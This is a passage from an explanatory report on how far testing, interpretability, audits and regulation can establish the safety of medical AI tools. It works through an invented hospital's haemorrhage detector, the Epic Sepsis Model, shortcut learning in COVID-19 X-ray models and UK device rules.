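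With this method, an assessor who starts out 90% sure reaches 95% after about 830 cases, compared with 3,000 under the zero-failure rule. An assessor who starts out 50% sure would need about 3,300. The reduction therefore depends entirely on the initial 90%, which someone has to justify.

For conventional software, the justification can come from checking the code against its specification. A small enough program might be free of faults, and careful development is evidence that it is. This argument is weaker for a haemorrhage detector. Zhao and colleagues point out that when people disagree about the right label for an image, some error is unavoidable however good the network is. They propose using evidence from development, such as mathematical proofs that small changes to an image leave the answer unchanged, but leave several steps of the argument as open problems. An assessor also could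 not start out 90% sure that a tool's miss rate is one in 10,000 when it has just missed ten haemorrhages out of 200.

The method is still useful, and its limits depend on the system. *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (Ashmore, 2014) argues that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all. Littlewood and Strigini also reject a single numerical limit for all software. But in 2025 Strigini still warned that confidence in a system after a period of safe operation depends heavily on confidence in it beforehand.

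### What every figure assumes

All these calculations assume that the test cases resemble those in real use, are independent of one another and are correctly labelled, and that the system does not change. The confidence interval for the head CT tool does not account for errors that arise when any of these assumptions is false.

Test cases resemble real use if testers draw them at random from the patients the system will be used on, or choose them in the same proportions. In an example from *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* (Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues, 2022), software must miss fewer than 0.2% of stop signs, with 99.99% confidence. On a test of 100,000 images with stop signs, it would have to miss fewer than 149. But if 0.05% of real images come from conditions the test did not cover, such as roads in another country, Kläs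 and colleagues assume the worst case and count them all as misses. This lowers the allowed miss rate under the tested conditions from 0.2% to about 0.15%.

The same reasoning applies to the hospital. If 2% of its haemorrhage patients are scanned on a new scanner that the test did not include, and the tool misses all of their haemorrhages, the expected number of misses rises from 25 a year to about 35. That assumption is pessimistic, but the test provides no evidence for a more optimistic one.

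Several scans from the same patient are not independent. If the 200 haemorrhage scans came from 100 patients with two nearly identical scans each, the test would provide only about as much information as 100 independent scans. The interval for sensitivity would then run from 89% to 98%, and the range for missed haemorrhages from 11 to 56 a year.

Wrong labels can make a tool look better than it is. Suppose the radiologists who labelled the scans overlooked five faint bleeds and the tool overlooked the same five. Those five misses would count as correct answers, and the tool would appear to have flagged 190 of 200 haemorrhages, or 95%, when it had really flagged 190 of 205, or 93%. Label errors matter even more for claims about rare failures. Testers cannot show that a tool misses fewer than one haemorrhage in a thousand if their labels are wrong for one in a hundred.

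### What an update does to the evidence

Test results strictly apply only to the version tested, so any update, including a repair, puts them in doubt. Littlewood and Strigini note that a bad fix could increase the failure rate by any amount, and that the only apparent way to gain confidence in a fix is to run the software for a long time without seeing it fail.

The hospital can recover part of its evidence by running the new version on the old test scans. Suppose the two versions give the same answer for all 200 scans with a haemorrhage. The zero-failure rule then limits changed answers to about 1.5% of haemorrhages, or seven a year. A measured sensitivity of 95% would still be roughly right after a change of that size. But 1.5% is 15 times the rate in a claim of less than one miss in a thousand, so the hospital could not carry that claim over to the new version, even if the old one had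 passed 3,000 cases without a failure.

Frequent updates also limit what the hospital can learn from ordinary use. If the manufacturer releases a new version every three months, each version is used on about 125 haemorrhages. Flagging all of them would support a claim that its miss rate is below 2.4%, but the count would start again with the next version. Researchers have extended the conservative Bayesian method to systems that change, but the assessor must also justify a belief about how far the old version's record applies to the new one.

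### Which error rates a hospital can measure

The table applies the zero-failure rule to the invented hospital and its 500 haemorrhages a year.

| Claimed miss rate | Haemorrhages needed, with no miss | Time to collect them |
|---|---|---|
| Below 5% | 59 | 6 weeks |
| Below 1% | 299 | 7 months |
| Below 1 in 1,000 | About 3,000 | 6 years |
| Below 1 in 100,000 | About 300,000 | 600 years |
| Below 1 in a million | About 3 million | 6,000 years |

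Testing can therefore measure error rates of a few per cent, and most of the accuracy figures that manufacturers publish are of this size, but it mostly cannot measure the rate of rare catastrophic errors. Six hundred such hospitals could collect 300,000 haemorrhages in a year, but they would all have to use the same version of the software and establish the right answer for every scan. The general engineering standard IEC 61508 recommends statistical testing of software but, as *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes, also acknowledges how hard it is to demonstrate ultra-high reliability that way.

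One way around the problem is to arrange work so that no patient's safety depends on an ultra-low failure rate. Littlewood and Strigini cite British nuclear guidelines that barred designers from assuming that safety-critical software failed less than once in 10,000 demands, so they had to add separate protection. In the head CT example, the radiologist who reads every scan provides similar protection.

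A second safeguard adds less if it tends to fail on the same cases as the first. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment in which researchers had 27 versions of one program written separately and ran them on a million inputs. The versions failed together far more often than they would have with independent errors. Similarly, a faint bleed is hard for both software and people to see. If the tool misses 5% of haemorrhages, the radiologist misses 2%, and their errors are independent, both would miss the same haemorrhage in one case in 1,000, or once every two years at this hospital. But if the radiologist misses a fifth of the haemorrhages that the tool misses, both would miss five every year.

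## Which failures do input-output tests miss?

A tool can fail because its new patients differ from the test patients, because the labels were wrong, or because clinicians respond to it badly. More test cases of the same kind will not reveal any of these problems.

### The Epic Sepsis Model at new hospitals

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was built or tested on and the data it receives in use. A model reproduces patterns in its training data, and some of those patterns hold only where the data came from. The National Academies describe a drone controller that learned by trial and error and beat the Swiss drone-racing champion by half a second. After a small change to the track, human champions easily outperformed it.

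The best-known medical case is the Epic Sepsis Model, which Epic Systems released in 2018 as part of its electronic health record software. Hundreds of US hospitals installed it. The model scores each patient's risk of sepsis from 0 to 100 and updates the score every 15 minutes. Wong, Otles and colleagues tested it on 38,455 hospitalisations, 7% of which involved sepsis, in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021). A later review, *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism*, lists the results as an AUC of 0.63, a sensitivity of 33% and a specificity of 83%. In 1,000 such hospitalisations, the model would catch about 23 of the 70 patients with sepsis and raise false alarms for about 160 others.

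Epic disputed the study, according to Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers said Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but Epic had defined sepsis by billing codes, which he considered imprecise. So distribution shift alone does not explain the gap between Epic's figures and Michigan's.

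Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) provided cleaner evidence in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. They ran the original model and its successor on the same 227,091 hospital encounters at four US health systems, using one definition of sepsis. The original model's AUC ranged from 0.65 at one site to 0.84 at another. Since the definition was the same everywhere, most of that spread must come from differences between the hospitals and their patients.

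Epic released the second version in 2022. Hospitals can adjust it to their own past records before switching it on, and all four sites did. It beat the original at every site, but its results still varied.

| Second version | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Alert threshold that catches 60% of sepsis cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Flagged patients who developed sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
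| Sepsis cases that began in the emergency department | 39% | 44% | 72% | 60% |
| Sepsis cases excluded for lack of an early blood count | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

The model did better where more of the sepsis began in the emergency department, probably because sepsis that starts later in a hospital stay is harder to predict. In the first hour, the model gives no reliable score without a blood count, so the researchers left out patients who developed sepsis before they had one (see the last row). At Michigan, the model's sensitivity was 60% among the remaining 70% of cases, so it caught about 42% of all sepsis cases.

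According to Epic, 95 healthcare organisations with 731 hospitals were using the second version by August 2025, while more than 100 organisations still used the original.

### Wrong labels

The 2026 sepsis study also had a problem with its labels. It counted an infection only if staff had taken a culture and given at least two doses of antibiotics. Patients whose sepsis nobody recognised or treated, whom an early warning could help most, were therefore labelled as not having sepsis. The test recorded a false alarm if the model flagged one of these patients and a correct answer if it didn't.

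Label errors can also cluster in one type of case. In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) examined MURA, a public collection of limb X-rays that other researchers had labelled "normal" or "abnormal". A radiologist reviewed the X-rays and found that 92% of those with fractures were labelled "abnormal", but only 60% of those with degenerative joint disease were. A model trained on these labels reached an AUC of 0.91 overall and 0.76 for degenerative disease. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues suggest that radiologists tend to leave unimportant findings out of their reports, and they think this particular weakness is unlikely to harm anyone.

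A larger test set labelled in the same way would repeat the same errors. Testers can estimate how common these errors are by having independent experts relabel a sample or by comparing the labels with what later happened to the patients.

### Collapsed lungs with and without drains

Even with correct labels, a planned subgroup analysis misses a group for whom a model works badly unless someone has thought of that group and recorded who belongs to it. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues call the problem of unrecognised groups hidden stratification.

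Their main example is pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, which can kill if untreated. Doctors commonly treat it by inserting a chest drain, a tube that is clearly visible on an X-ray. The team took a model trained on a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays, and a radiologist looked through its errors. Many of the collapsed lungs the model missed had no drain. The radiologist then labelled every pneumothorax in the test set by whether a drain was present.

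| Pneumothorax cases | AUC | Flags that were right |
|---|---|---|
| With a chest drain | 0.94 | 90% |
| Without a chest drain | 0.77 | 60% |
| All | 0.87 | |

Drains were visible in 80% of the cases, so the overall figure mostly measured performance on patients doctors had already treated. The model was much worse at finding patients who still needed treatment.

The same could happen to the invented hospital's haemorrhage tool, which flagged 190 of 200 haemorrhages in its test. If 160 of the 200 were on follow-up scans of patients already in treatment, the tool could have flagged all 160 but only 30 of the 40 new bleeds. Its sensitivity would then be 95% across the whole test but 75% for new bleeds, which the hospital bought it to find.

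A reviewer can examine a model's errors, as the radiologist did, using only its inputs and outputs. But the reviewer has to notice a pattern, and a rare group may produce too few errors to show one. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues also tried an automatic search that grouped cases by the model's internal representation of them, which requires more than black-box access. For pneumothorax, the search produced one group with many errors, where 17% of cases had drains, and another with few errors, where 84% did. On the limb X-rays, it failed to separate the groups usefully.

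Recent papers still treat the problem as unsolved. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) notes that clinically relevant failures do not always match the patient details developers have on record. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) points out that training teaches a network to ignore variation irrelevant to its task, such as small differences in how a machine took the image. Automatic grouping based on the network's internal representation may therefore miss that variation even when it causes errors.

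### Shortcuts in COVID-19 detectors

The chest drain is also a shortcut, a feature that accompanies the disease in the training data without being a sign of it. In 2020, many researchers reported models that detected COVID-19 on chest X-rays with high accuracy. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (2020), DeGrave, Janizek and Lee rebuilt such models to find out what they had learned.

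Like the earlier researchers, they took X-rays with and without COVID-19 from different places. The 408 positive images came from scientific publications and websites, and the 112,120 negative images from a single US hospital. Any consistent difference between the two sources, such as the style of lettering, would therefore predict the disease perfectly. Janizek told the University of Washington's Allen School of computer science (2021) that this lets a system learn to recognise datasets instead of disease.

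The models did well on held-out images from the same sources but lost half their predictive performance on images from hospitals around Valencia, Spain. Simpler models had the same problem. Models trained on the Spanish images also did much worse when tested on the other images, even though the Spanish positives and negatives came from one region.

To find the shortcuts, the team highlighted the parts of each image that most affected a model's answer. These often included the markers that label the left or right side of the body. The team then swapped markers between positive and negative X-rays. A marker in the style common in positive images raised the predicted odds of COVID-19, and the change was larger than when the team swapped random patches of the same size. The swap was a black-box test, but the team knew what to swap because it could inspect the model.

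External validation exposed these shortcuts because the Spanish markers looked different, but it can miss a shortcut that works at both places. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam in both collections, so a model could use either to guess who had COVID-19 and still do well at a new hospital. Its answers would get worse, though, as soon as the link between the cue and the disease changed. A doctor who took the model's answer as evidence about the patient's lungs would also be misled, since the answer might only reflect the patient's sex, which the doctor already knew.

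Later work suggests that careful data collection removes some shortcuts. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* tested four collections of COVID-19 X-rays. In COVIDx, which computer scientists had assembled, differences in sharpness and contrast revealed the diagnosis. The three collections curated by medical professionals had no such differences. This result rules out only the kinds of shortcut the researchers looked for.

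### What the tool does to its users

A test of the model alone cannot reveal automation bias, users' tendency to rely too heavily on a tool, because no clinician takes part.

The haemorrhage tool could fail to reduce missed diagnoses, despite its 95% sensitivity, if radiologists check unflagged scans less carefully. The tool flags 475 of the hospital's 500 haemorrhages a year and misses 25. Suppose that a radiologist working alone would miss 10 of the 500: 5 that the tool flags and 5 that it misses. If the same radiologist, using the tool, finds all 475 flagged haemorrhages but misses 10 of the other 25, the total is still 10 a year.

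Hagiwara, Fitch and Trapp (2026), in *Safety design guidelines for clinician–AI interaction in computer-aided diagnosis systems*, analysed how a clinician and a diagnostic system can fail together. They mapped who controls and informs whom, then considered what happens if each action is missing, wrong or badly timed. The hazards they list include automation bias and its opposite, algorithm aversion, in which a clinician rejects correct advice. This kind of analysis helps testers decide what to look for, but measuring how often clinicians make either mistake takes a reader study or a trial.

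The effect of a sepsis alert depends on how staff respond to it. With the second Epic model, staff would have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts for each one that correctly warned of sepsis within the next 12 hours, which could cause alert fatigue. *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism* describes a study of another alert system, TREWS, that covered 6,877 patients with sepsis at five hospitals. When a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours, mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower after statistical adjustment. Quick responses were not randomly assigned, so the patients who received them may have differed from the rest in other ways.

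### Drift after deployment

Drift is distribution shift that develops over time where a model is already in use. Hospitals buy new scanners, change their routines and treat new kinds of patients, so a test score from two years ago was measured under conditions that may no longer exist.

The model can also cause drift. If a sepsis alert prompts doctors to order more cultures and antibiotics, and those orders are part of the definition of sepsis, more flagged patients will count as true cases and the model will appear to have become more accurate. Wong, Currey and colleagues acknowledged that this could have inflated their results. They found no significant change in sepsis rates after the new model was introduced, which is somewhat reassuring. However, they describe the problem as widely recognised and without a standard solution.

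In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), D'Amour, Heller and colleagues simulated a change in hospital routine to test a model that predicts acute kidney injury up to 48 hours ahead. The model was built on the records of 703,782 patients of the US Department of Veterans Affairs. Staff usually take routine blood samples in the morning and extra samples from sicker patients at other times, so the timing of a test partly reflects how worried the staff are. The researchers shifted the recorded times and, in a second test, also removed blood tests not directly relevant to kidney injury. The model became less accurate. Its accuracy might fall in a similar way at a hospital that moved its morning blood round to the evening, even if the patients' health did not change.

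### Which failures better testing can catch

Each of these failures has a black-box test that can reveal it, although some of the tests are expensive.

| Failure | Test that can reveal it | What the test depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Distribution shift | Validation at each new site | Labelled local cases |
| Wrong labels | Independent relabelling, or comparison with later outcomes | Experts' time or long follow-up |
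| Hidden subgroup | Expert review of errors, then separate scoring | Someone recognising the pattern |
| Shortcut | Changing the suspected feature | Someone suspecting it |
| Automation bias | Reader study or randomised trial | Clinicians behaving as they do at work |
| Drift | Repeating the test | New labelled cases for as long as the tool is in use |

Testers have only partial control over drift, because a test completed today can't include next year's patients. Regulators therefore also have rules on monitoring products after sale.

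### Equal scores, different models

In the kidney injury experiment, D'Amour and colleagues trained 15 versions of the model, which all scored almost the same on ordinary held-out data. When the researchers altered the records, the scores spread out. They then compared two versions that differed only in their random seed, the number that determines the random starting values for training. The alterations reversed many of each version's decisions, but mostly for different patients.

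D'Amour and colleagues call a training process underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on held-out data. Such models can behave very differently elsewhere, and nothing in the process selects the one that will work. Their simplest example is a standard equation for an epidemic. Early on, infections grow at a rate of

growth rate = β − 1/D

where β is the rate at which an infected person infects others and D is how long that person stays infectious. If β is 0.3 a day and D is 10 days, the growth rate is 0.2 a day. If β is 0.7 and D is 2 days, it is also 0.2. Both versions fit the early case counts equally well. But if the epidemic runs its course in a population with no immunity, the first predicts that 30% of people will be infected at the peak and the second predicts less than 5%. More early case counts would not help anyone choose between them.

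The researchers looked for the same effect in medical imaging. They trained ten copies of a model that detects diabetic eye disease, changing only the random starting values in the last stage of training, and tested them on photographs from a type of camera absent from the training data. The copies' AUCs varied more on the new camera than on the standard test, and chance was unlikely to explain the difference (p = 0.007). Evidence from a model that classifies skin conditions was weaker. Accuracy varied more than chance would suggest for one of the four skin types analysed (p = 0.03), but with four comparisons, chance alone would produce at least one result that strong about 11% of the time.

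The effect was clearest for everyday photographs. Fifty copies of an image classifier averaged 75.9% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions, average accuracy fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points.

### How far stress tests help

Underspecification is the strongest argument that black-box testing has a limit in principle. Testers can add patients from a new hospital if a test lacks them, but for any finite set of test cases, many possible models will agree on every one of those cases and disagree on others. This has always been true of software, but it is a practical problem for machine learning because ordinary training produces such models by accident, as D'Amour and colleagues showed.

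The argument undermines any claim that a model's average accuracy in testing will extend to patients whom the sample did not represent, such as those scanned on next year's machine. A claim about average accuracy in the population that testers sampled at random still stands, because a random sample measures the model's error rate there however the model works. The argument also doesn't mean that a particular model is wrong, since training may have happened to produce a good one.

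Stress tests can catch some of these failures. Each one rules out models that behave badly in a particular way, and developers can sometimes fix the fault without hurting performance. When D'Amour and colleagues trained a kidney injury model without any information about the time of day, it did just as well on held-out data. But they also found that a model's result on one stress test often predicted its result on another poorly. A haemorrhage tool that gives the same answers when scans are tilted may still fail on a new scanner, so testers have to think of each requirement, check it separately and repeat the check after every retraining.

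The number of combinations to test grows quickly as conditions are added. Suppose the invented hospital wanted to check its tool on eight scanner models, four age groups, both sexes, six types of bleed and three levels of image quality, which make 1,152 combinations. To support a claim that the miss rate is below 5% in every combination, the tool would have to detect 59 out of 59 haemorrhages in each. The hospital would need 136 years to collect the roughly 68,000 haemorrhages required. Testers can reduce this number by assuming that some conditions don't interact, for example that a scanner's effect is the same at every age, but a black-box test cannot confirm that assumption for combinations nobody has tried.

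Developers can also train several copies of a model and see where their answers differ, which requires no labels. A hospital cannot do this because it receives only one finished model. In the photograph experiment, pairs of copies disagreed on 24.5% of ordinary images and on 50.9% of images that showed the same kinds of object in unusual settings. If copies disagreed on a scan, the developer would know that the training data did not determine the answer. But if every copy had learned the same shortcut, they would all agree and the comparison would not reveal the problem.

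## Does access to the model's inner workings make the evidence stronger?

If two models with the same test score can behave differently on new patients, an obvious response is to examine their inner workings, but researchers disagree about how much that would help. Holm (2023), in *On the Justified Use of AI Decision Support in Evidence-Based Medicine*, distinguishes two positions. On the "Validation View", a clinician may rely on a black-box system that has passed the kind of tests medicine applies to drugs and devices. On the "Explanation View", the clinician must also have an explanation of why the system gave a particular output. Other researchers want developers to build interpretable models, or want outside auditors to inspect opaque ones.

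### The comparison with drugs

Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and they still don't fully understand why lithium steadies mood. Treatments based on plausible theories have also harmed patients. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed that removing as much breast tissue as possible would make cancer less likely to return, until trials showed they were wrong. Supporters of the Validation View conclude that doctors understand causes too poorly to trust a good explanation over a measured result.

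Babic, Gerke and colleagues make the same comparison in *Beware explanations from AI in health care* (2021). Many doctors prescribe a drug without knowing the details of its trials, because they trust the regulator and the experts who know them. Babic and colleagues want regulators to require well-designed trials, at least for higher-risk systems, but not to require explanations in general, because that could rule out some of the most accurate models. For example, if the invented hospital had to replace its haemorrhage tool, which has a sensitivity of 95%, with a more explainable one with a sensitivity of 90%, the number of missed haemorrhages would rise from 25 to 50 a year.

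The comparison with drugs holds for a trial like MASAI, whose result did not depend on knowing how the software scored a mammogram. It is weaker in other respects. A drug's molecule stays the same after its trial, but the program that MASAI tested already has a newer version. The kidney model from Toronto stopped working when a hospital saved its images in a different file format, which could not happen to a drug. People share most of their biology, so doctors have some reason to expect that a drug tested in Sweden will work in Canada, whereas a model may have learned a pattern that exists only at the hospitals that supplied its data. Drugs can also work less well in patients unlike those in the trial, so the difference is partly one of degree.

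All this undermines the idea that one good trial is enough, but it doesn't show that looking inside a model would help, because a hospital could test the model again instead. A more practical problem is the lack of trials. Babic and colleagues noted in 2021 that most AI devices had entered the US market by showing they were equivalent to an existing product, usually without clinical trials.

### Models simple enough to read

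In a well-known case, researchers built models to predict which patients with pneumonia would die. The most accurate, a neural network, rated patients with asthma as lower risk than others. Patients with asthma did die less often in the data, because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care, where the extra treatment saved lives. But a doctor who used the score to decide who could go home would have sent away some of the patients who most needed treatment. The researchers preferred a less accurate model in which they could see and change the weight given to asthma.

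A test on held-out data would not have revealed the problem, because the held-out patients with asthma had also received intensive care. Defenders of opaque models reply that the mistake was using a prediction of death under usual care to decide who should get that care, and that testers should validate a model for the exact decision it will inform. This advice is sound, but a trial of that decision could harm patients with asthma before anyone noticed the problem, whereas a doctor reading a simple model could spot it before the trial.

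Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that developers should start with models restricted to a readable form, such as a short list of rules or a sum of a few terms. She calls it a myth that a readable model must be less accurate. When each input already means something, as age or blood pressure does, simple and complex models often perform about equally well. In a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms she compared on a fixed dataset differed in performance by at most 1%. The team improved performance more by interpreting the results, which let them correct errors in the data.

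Her other main example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again. It needs more than 130 pieces of information, yet a model with three rules about age and past crimes is equally accurate. The shorter model also leaves less room for typing errors. If staff mistype 1% of entries, about 73% of forms with 130 entries will contain at least one error (1 − 0.99^130).

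Neither example involves medical images. Rudin accepts that deep learning has brought major gains in computer vision and that readability is harder to define there, but she thinks developers can build some forms of it into image models without losing accuracy. Babic and colleagues accept that simple models can do just as well on a few well-organised patient records. They would even give up some accuracy for a readable model in a system that allocated scarce dialysis machines, because patients are owed a fair procedure. The dispute is therefore mostly about systems like the haemorrhage detector, whose inputs are hundreds of thousands of pixel values that mean nothing individually.

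### Heat maps

Developers of image-reading systems often provide post hoc explanations, which they compute after the model has given its answer. One kind is a second, simpler model trained to imitate the first model's outputs. Another is a heat map, which colours the parts of an image that most affected the answer. Developers can make a heat map with only black-box access by covering a small square of the scan, running the model again, recording how far its score falls, and repeating this for every square. Other methods use the model's internal calculations.

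Rudin argues that explanations of this kind cannot be completely faithful, because a simple model that reproduced the black box perfectly would make the black box unnecessary. A simple model that agrees with the black box on 90% of cases is wrong about the other 10%, and even where the two agree, they may have used different features.

Heat maps also don't show how the model used the areas they highlight. Rudin shows two maps for the same photograph of a dog, one for the evidence that it is a Siberian husky and one for the evidence that it is a transverse flute, and they look essentially the same. Holm describes a related objection by Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021), known as the interpretability gap. A map shows where the model found something important but not what it found, and clinicians tend to assume that the model responded to whatever they would have noticed themselves. If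 a map highlighted a bright crescent beside the skull, a radiologist might take it as confirmation of a bleed when the model had responded to a streak produced by the scanner.

Harvard Catalyst's *Approach to Demystify Black Box AI Not Ready for Prime Time* reports on a test of seven heat-map methods on chest X-rays. Two radiologists outlined ten kinds of finding to provide the reference answers, and three others outlined them independently to show how well people could do. On average, maps from the best method overlapped with the reference outlines 24% less than the second group's outlines did, and for lung lesions they overlapped 76% less. The maps did better than the second group on two of the ten kinds of finding, and did worst on findings that were small or had complicated shapes.

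The model was very good at recognising X-rays that showed tubes and other medical devices, with an AUC of 0.97. Yet the hottest point on the heat map lay on the device in only about 36% of the images that showed one. The researchers could not tell whether the model or the heat-map method was to blame. A map that highlights the wrong place may be inaccurate, or it may accurately show that the model relies on a shortcut, and a radiologist looking at a single scan cannot tell which. Rajpurkar, one of the researchers, said the maps were "not yet reliable enough to validate individual clinical decisions", though some clinics already used them for quality assurance.

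### Helping a clinician with one patient

The case for giving clinicians explanations is strongest when they make choices with their patients. Holm gives the example of an opaque system that recommends a double mastectomy. A doctor who knows only that the system is accurate cannot tell the patient why this treatment is better than the alternatives, so the patient cannot make an informed choice. Holm accepts that validated accuracy may be enough for some other decisions. It is probably enough for a triage flag, which only changes the order in which a radiologist reads the scans.

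Patients may need explanations that current methods cannot supply. *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2025) argues that even approximate explanations can help clinicians understand how a system behaves, justify their decisions and make more accurate ones. Holm makes a similar point with the ideal gas law, which simplifies how gases behave but still helps people understand them. Babic and colleagues instead expect explanations to give clinicians a false sense of understanding, and they point out that changing a few pixels can produce a very different explanation.

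Reader studies could show who is right. At the invented hospital, some radiologists would see only the haemorrhage tool's flags, while others would also see heat maps. The organisers should report results separately for the cases the tool got wrong. If heat maps merely made radiologists more willing to agree with the tool, they would improve decisions where it was right and worsen them where it was wrong. An overall score could hide the worse decisions, because the tool is usually right.

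Clinicians have little reason to treat a heat map as a check on a particular tool's answer until such studies show a benefit for that tool. Stan, Stiglic and Juarez (2026), in *Explainable artificial intelligence for trustworthy and human-centric healthcare*, make the general point that an explanation can be persuasive but provide little evidence that a prediction is dependable. Theunissen and Browning (2022), in *Putting explainable AI in context*, doubt that either explanations of individual decisions or high accuracy alone addresses the worries of professionals who use these systems.

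### Finding faults

Unreliable explanations are much less of a problem for developers, because they can test whatever an explanation suggests. For example, DeGrave and colleagues swapped the markers on the COVID-19 X-rays and confirmed what their heat maps had suggested. If the maps had been misleading, the researchers would have wasted an experiment. Babic and colleagues also accept this use of explanations.

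White-box access makes the search for faults faster. Suppose a tool gives a scan a score s, and xᵢ is the brightness of pixel i. A tester who wants to know how sensitive the score is to each pixel needs the gradient, which is the list of all the values

∂s/∂xᵢ ≈ (score after brightening pixel i by h − original score) / h

where h is a small amount. With black-box access, the tester has to run the tool again for every pixel, which means 262,144 runs for one CT image of 512 by 512 pixels. With the model's parameters, a computer can calculate the whole gradient in one pass backwards through the network. The tester can then use it to look for the smallest change that makes the tool miss a bleed.

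Casper and colleagues review evidence that such attacks are more effective than unguided black-box searches. They also point out that white-box access lets auditors study the parts of a system separately. If the haemorrhage tool missed a bleed, an engineer could check whether the network had failed to detect it or a later filter had suppressed the flag.

Most of this evidence comes from language models and general image classifiers. The results in medicine are mixed. For example, Oakden-Rayner and colleagues' automatic search worked for collapsed lungs but not for limb X-rays. Some faults that attacks find may never matter, because no real scanner produces the altered pattern. An engineer has to check whether a scanner could produce it before deciding how serious the fault is.

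### Supporting a safety claim

Finding a fault can disprove a claim that a system is safe. Supporting the claim is harder, because it requires evidence that serious faults are absent or rare. Casper and colleagues argue that auditors who understood the computations inside a model could predict its behaviour for whole classes of input, including inputs nobody had tested.

An assessor who feared that the haemorrhage tool relied on differences between scanners could use an existing technique called probing, which involves training a simple classifier to guess the scanner from the network's internal values. If the classifier failed, that would be some evidence that the tool was not using this information, though a better classifier might have succeeded. If the simple classifier succeeded, the assessor would know only that the information was there, and the tool might still ignore it.

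Researchers have studied in detail how networks carry out some simple tasks, but in 2024 Casper and colleagues described doing this at scale as an open challenge. One method they consider promising, the sparse autoencoder, breaks a network's internal activity into features that people can try to interpret. Even if people interpreted them correctly, a hospital could not tell from that alone how often the features lead to a missed bleed.

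So inspection cannot yet replace test cases. In a Bayesian analysis, inspection could strengthen the prior, but a convincing heat map would not justify running fewer tests. Mathematical proofs can support some narrower claims.

### Training data, development records and test logs

An assessor with all of a model's parameters might still not know which hospitals supplied its training scans. *The AI/ML Wars* (2022) notes that post hoc explanations don't reveal the data used to build a model. Many of the failures that black-box tests miss begin in that data. In the COVID-19 studies, for example, a list of the images' sources would have been enough to reveal the danger.

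| What an assessor may want to know | Where to look |
|---|---|
| Were any patients in both the training and the test data? | Patient identifiers |
| Which scanners and file formats did the training data cover? | Training data |
| Who labelled the scans, and how often did they disagree? | Labelling records |
| How many versions did the developer test before choosing one? | Test logs |
| Which weaknesses did the developer already know about? | Internal test reports |
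| Can the network's internal values reveal the scanner? | The model itself |

Test logs matter because repeated testing can inflate a score. Suppose a developer tests 20 versions of the haemorrhage tool on the same 200 haemorrhages, and each version has a true sensitivity of 90%. If their scores vary independently, the best will average about 94% by chance. A hospital that saw only the best score would think the tool missed 30 haemorrhages a year, when it missed 50. In practice the versions would make many of the same errors, so the inflation would be smaller, but without the logs an assessor would have no reason to suspect it.

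Casper and colleagues add that knowing what a developer has already tested helps auditors choose different tests, and that development records help them trace a fault to its cause. For many clinical tools, these records are probably more useful to an assessor than the parameters, and reading them takes less specialist skill. But they can be incomplete or wrong, so the assessor still needs to test the finished product.

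Companies worry that auditors will leak their models or trade secrets. Casper and colleagues suggest letting auditors run their analyses through a remote connection that never releases the parameters, or having them work in a secure room at the company. The International Atomic Energy Agency already employs more than 300 nuclear inspectors, who work on site. Inspecting medical training data on site could also help protect patients' privacy. But developers have strong incentives to limit access unless the law requires it. As far as Casper and colleagues could tell in early 2024, every external audit of a leading AI system had been black-box.

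## What do medical regulators require before and after a product is sold?

A regulator can keep a product off the market until the company supplies its development records, whereas a hospital can only ask the vendor for them. These records are based on two international standards, ISO 14971 for risk management and IEC 62304 for the software life cycle.

Most medical device rules date from a time when products changed little after sale. Machine learning products get frequent updates and can perform differently at each hospital, so regulators have to decide how much to check before sale and how much to monitor afterwards. The United Kingdom agreed to a broad reform of its approach in October 2026.

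### When software counts as a medical device

Whether a product is a medical device depends on its intended use, which is the manufacturer's statement of what the product is for, which patients it is for and who will use it. Two products with nearly identical code can therefore face different rules.

The UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) treats only some ambient voice technology, which listens to a consultation and drafts the notes, as a medical device. Its guidance excludes some products that only transcribe, summarise, draft letters or suggest clinical codes for a clinician to review, according to *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility*, an article from the health technology news site HTN. An excluded product can still harm a patient. If a summary leaves out a penicillin allergy and the clinician doesn't notice,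 the next doctor may prescribe penicillin. The MHRA tells users of excluded products to consider what information and practices they need for safe use, which leaves much of the checking to the hospital.

Relying on the manufacturer's statement also gives companies a reason to word it narrowly. The MHRA plans to consult on a test that also considers what a product does, how it is designed and where people use it, according to *UK Regulation Of AI In Healthcare Will Move To Lifecycle Monitoring* (2026) by the law firm Burges Salmon. Such a test might make it harder for a company to keep a diagnostic product outside the rules by calling it an administrative aid.

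techUK's *Safe, Fast and Trusted*, a statement from a technology trade body, describes a proposal to regulate only the medical functions of products that also do clerical work. A note-taking assistant that also warned of drug interactions could face medical device rules for the warnings but not for the notes. But one function may depend on another. If the assistant transcribes a drug's name incorrectly, its warning will be wrong too.

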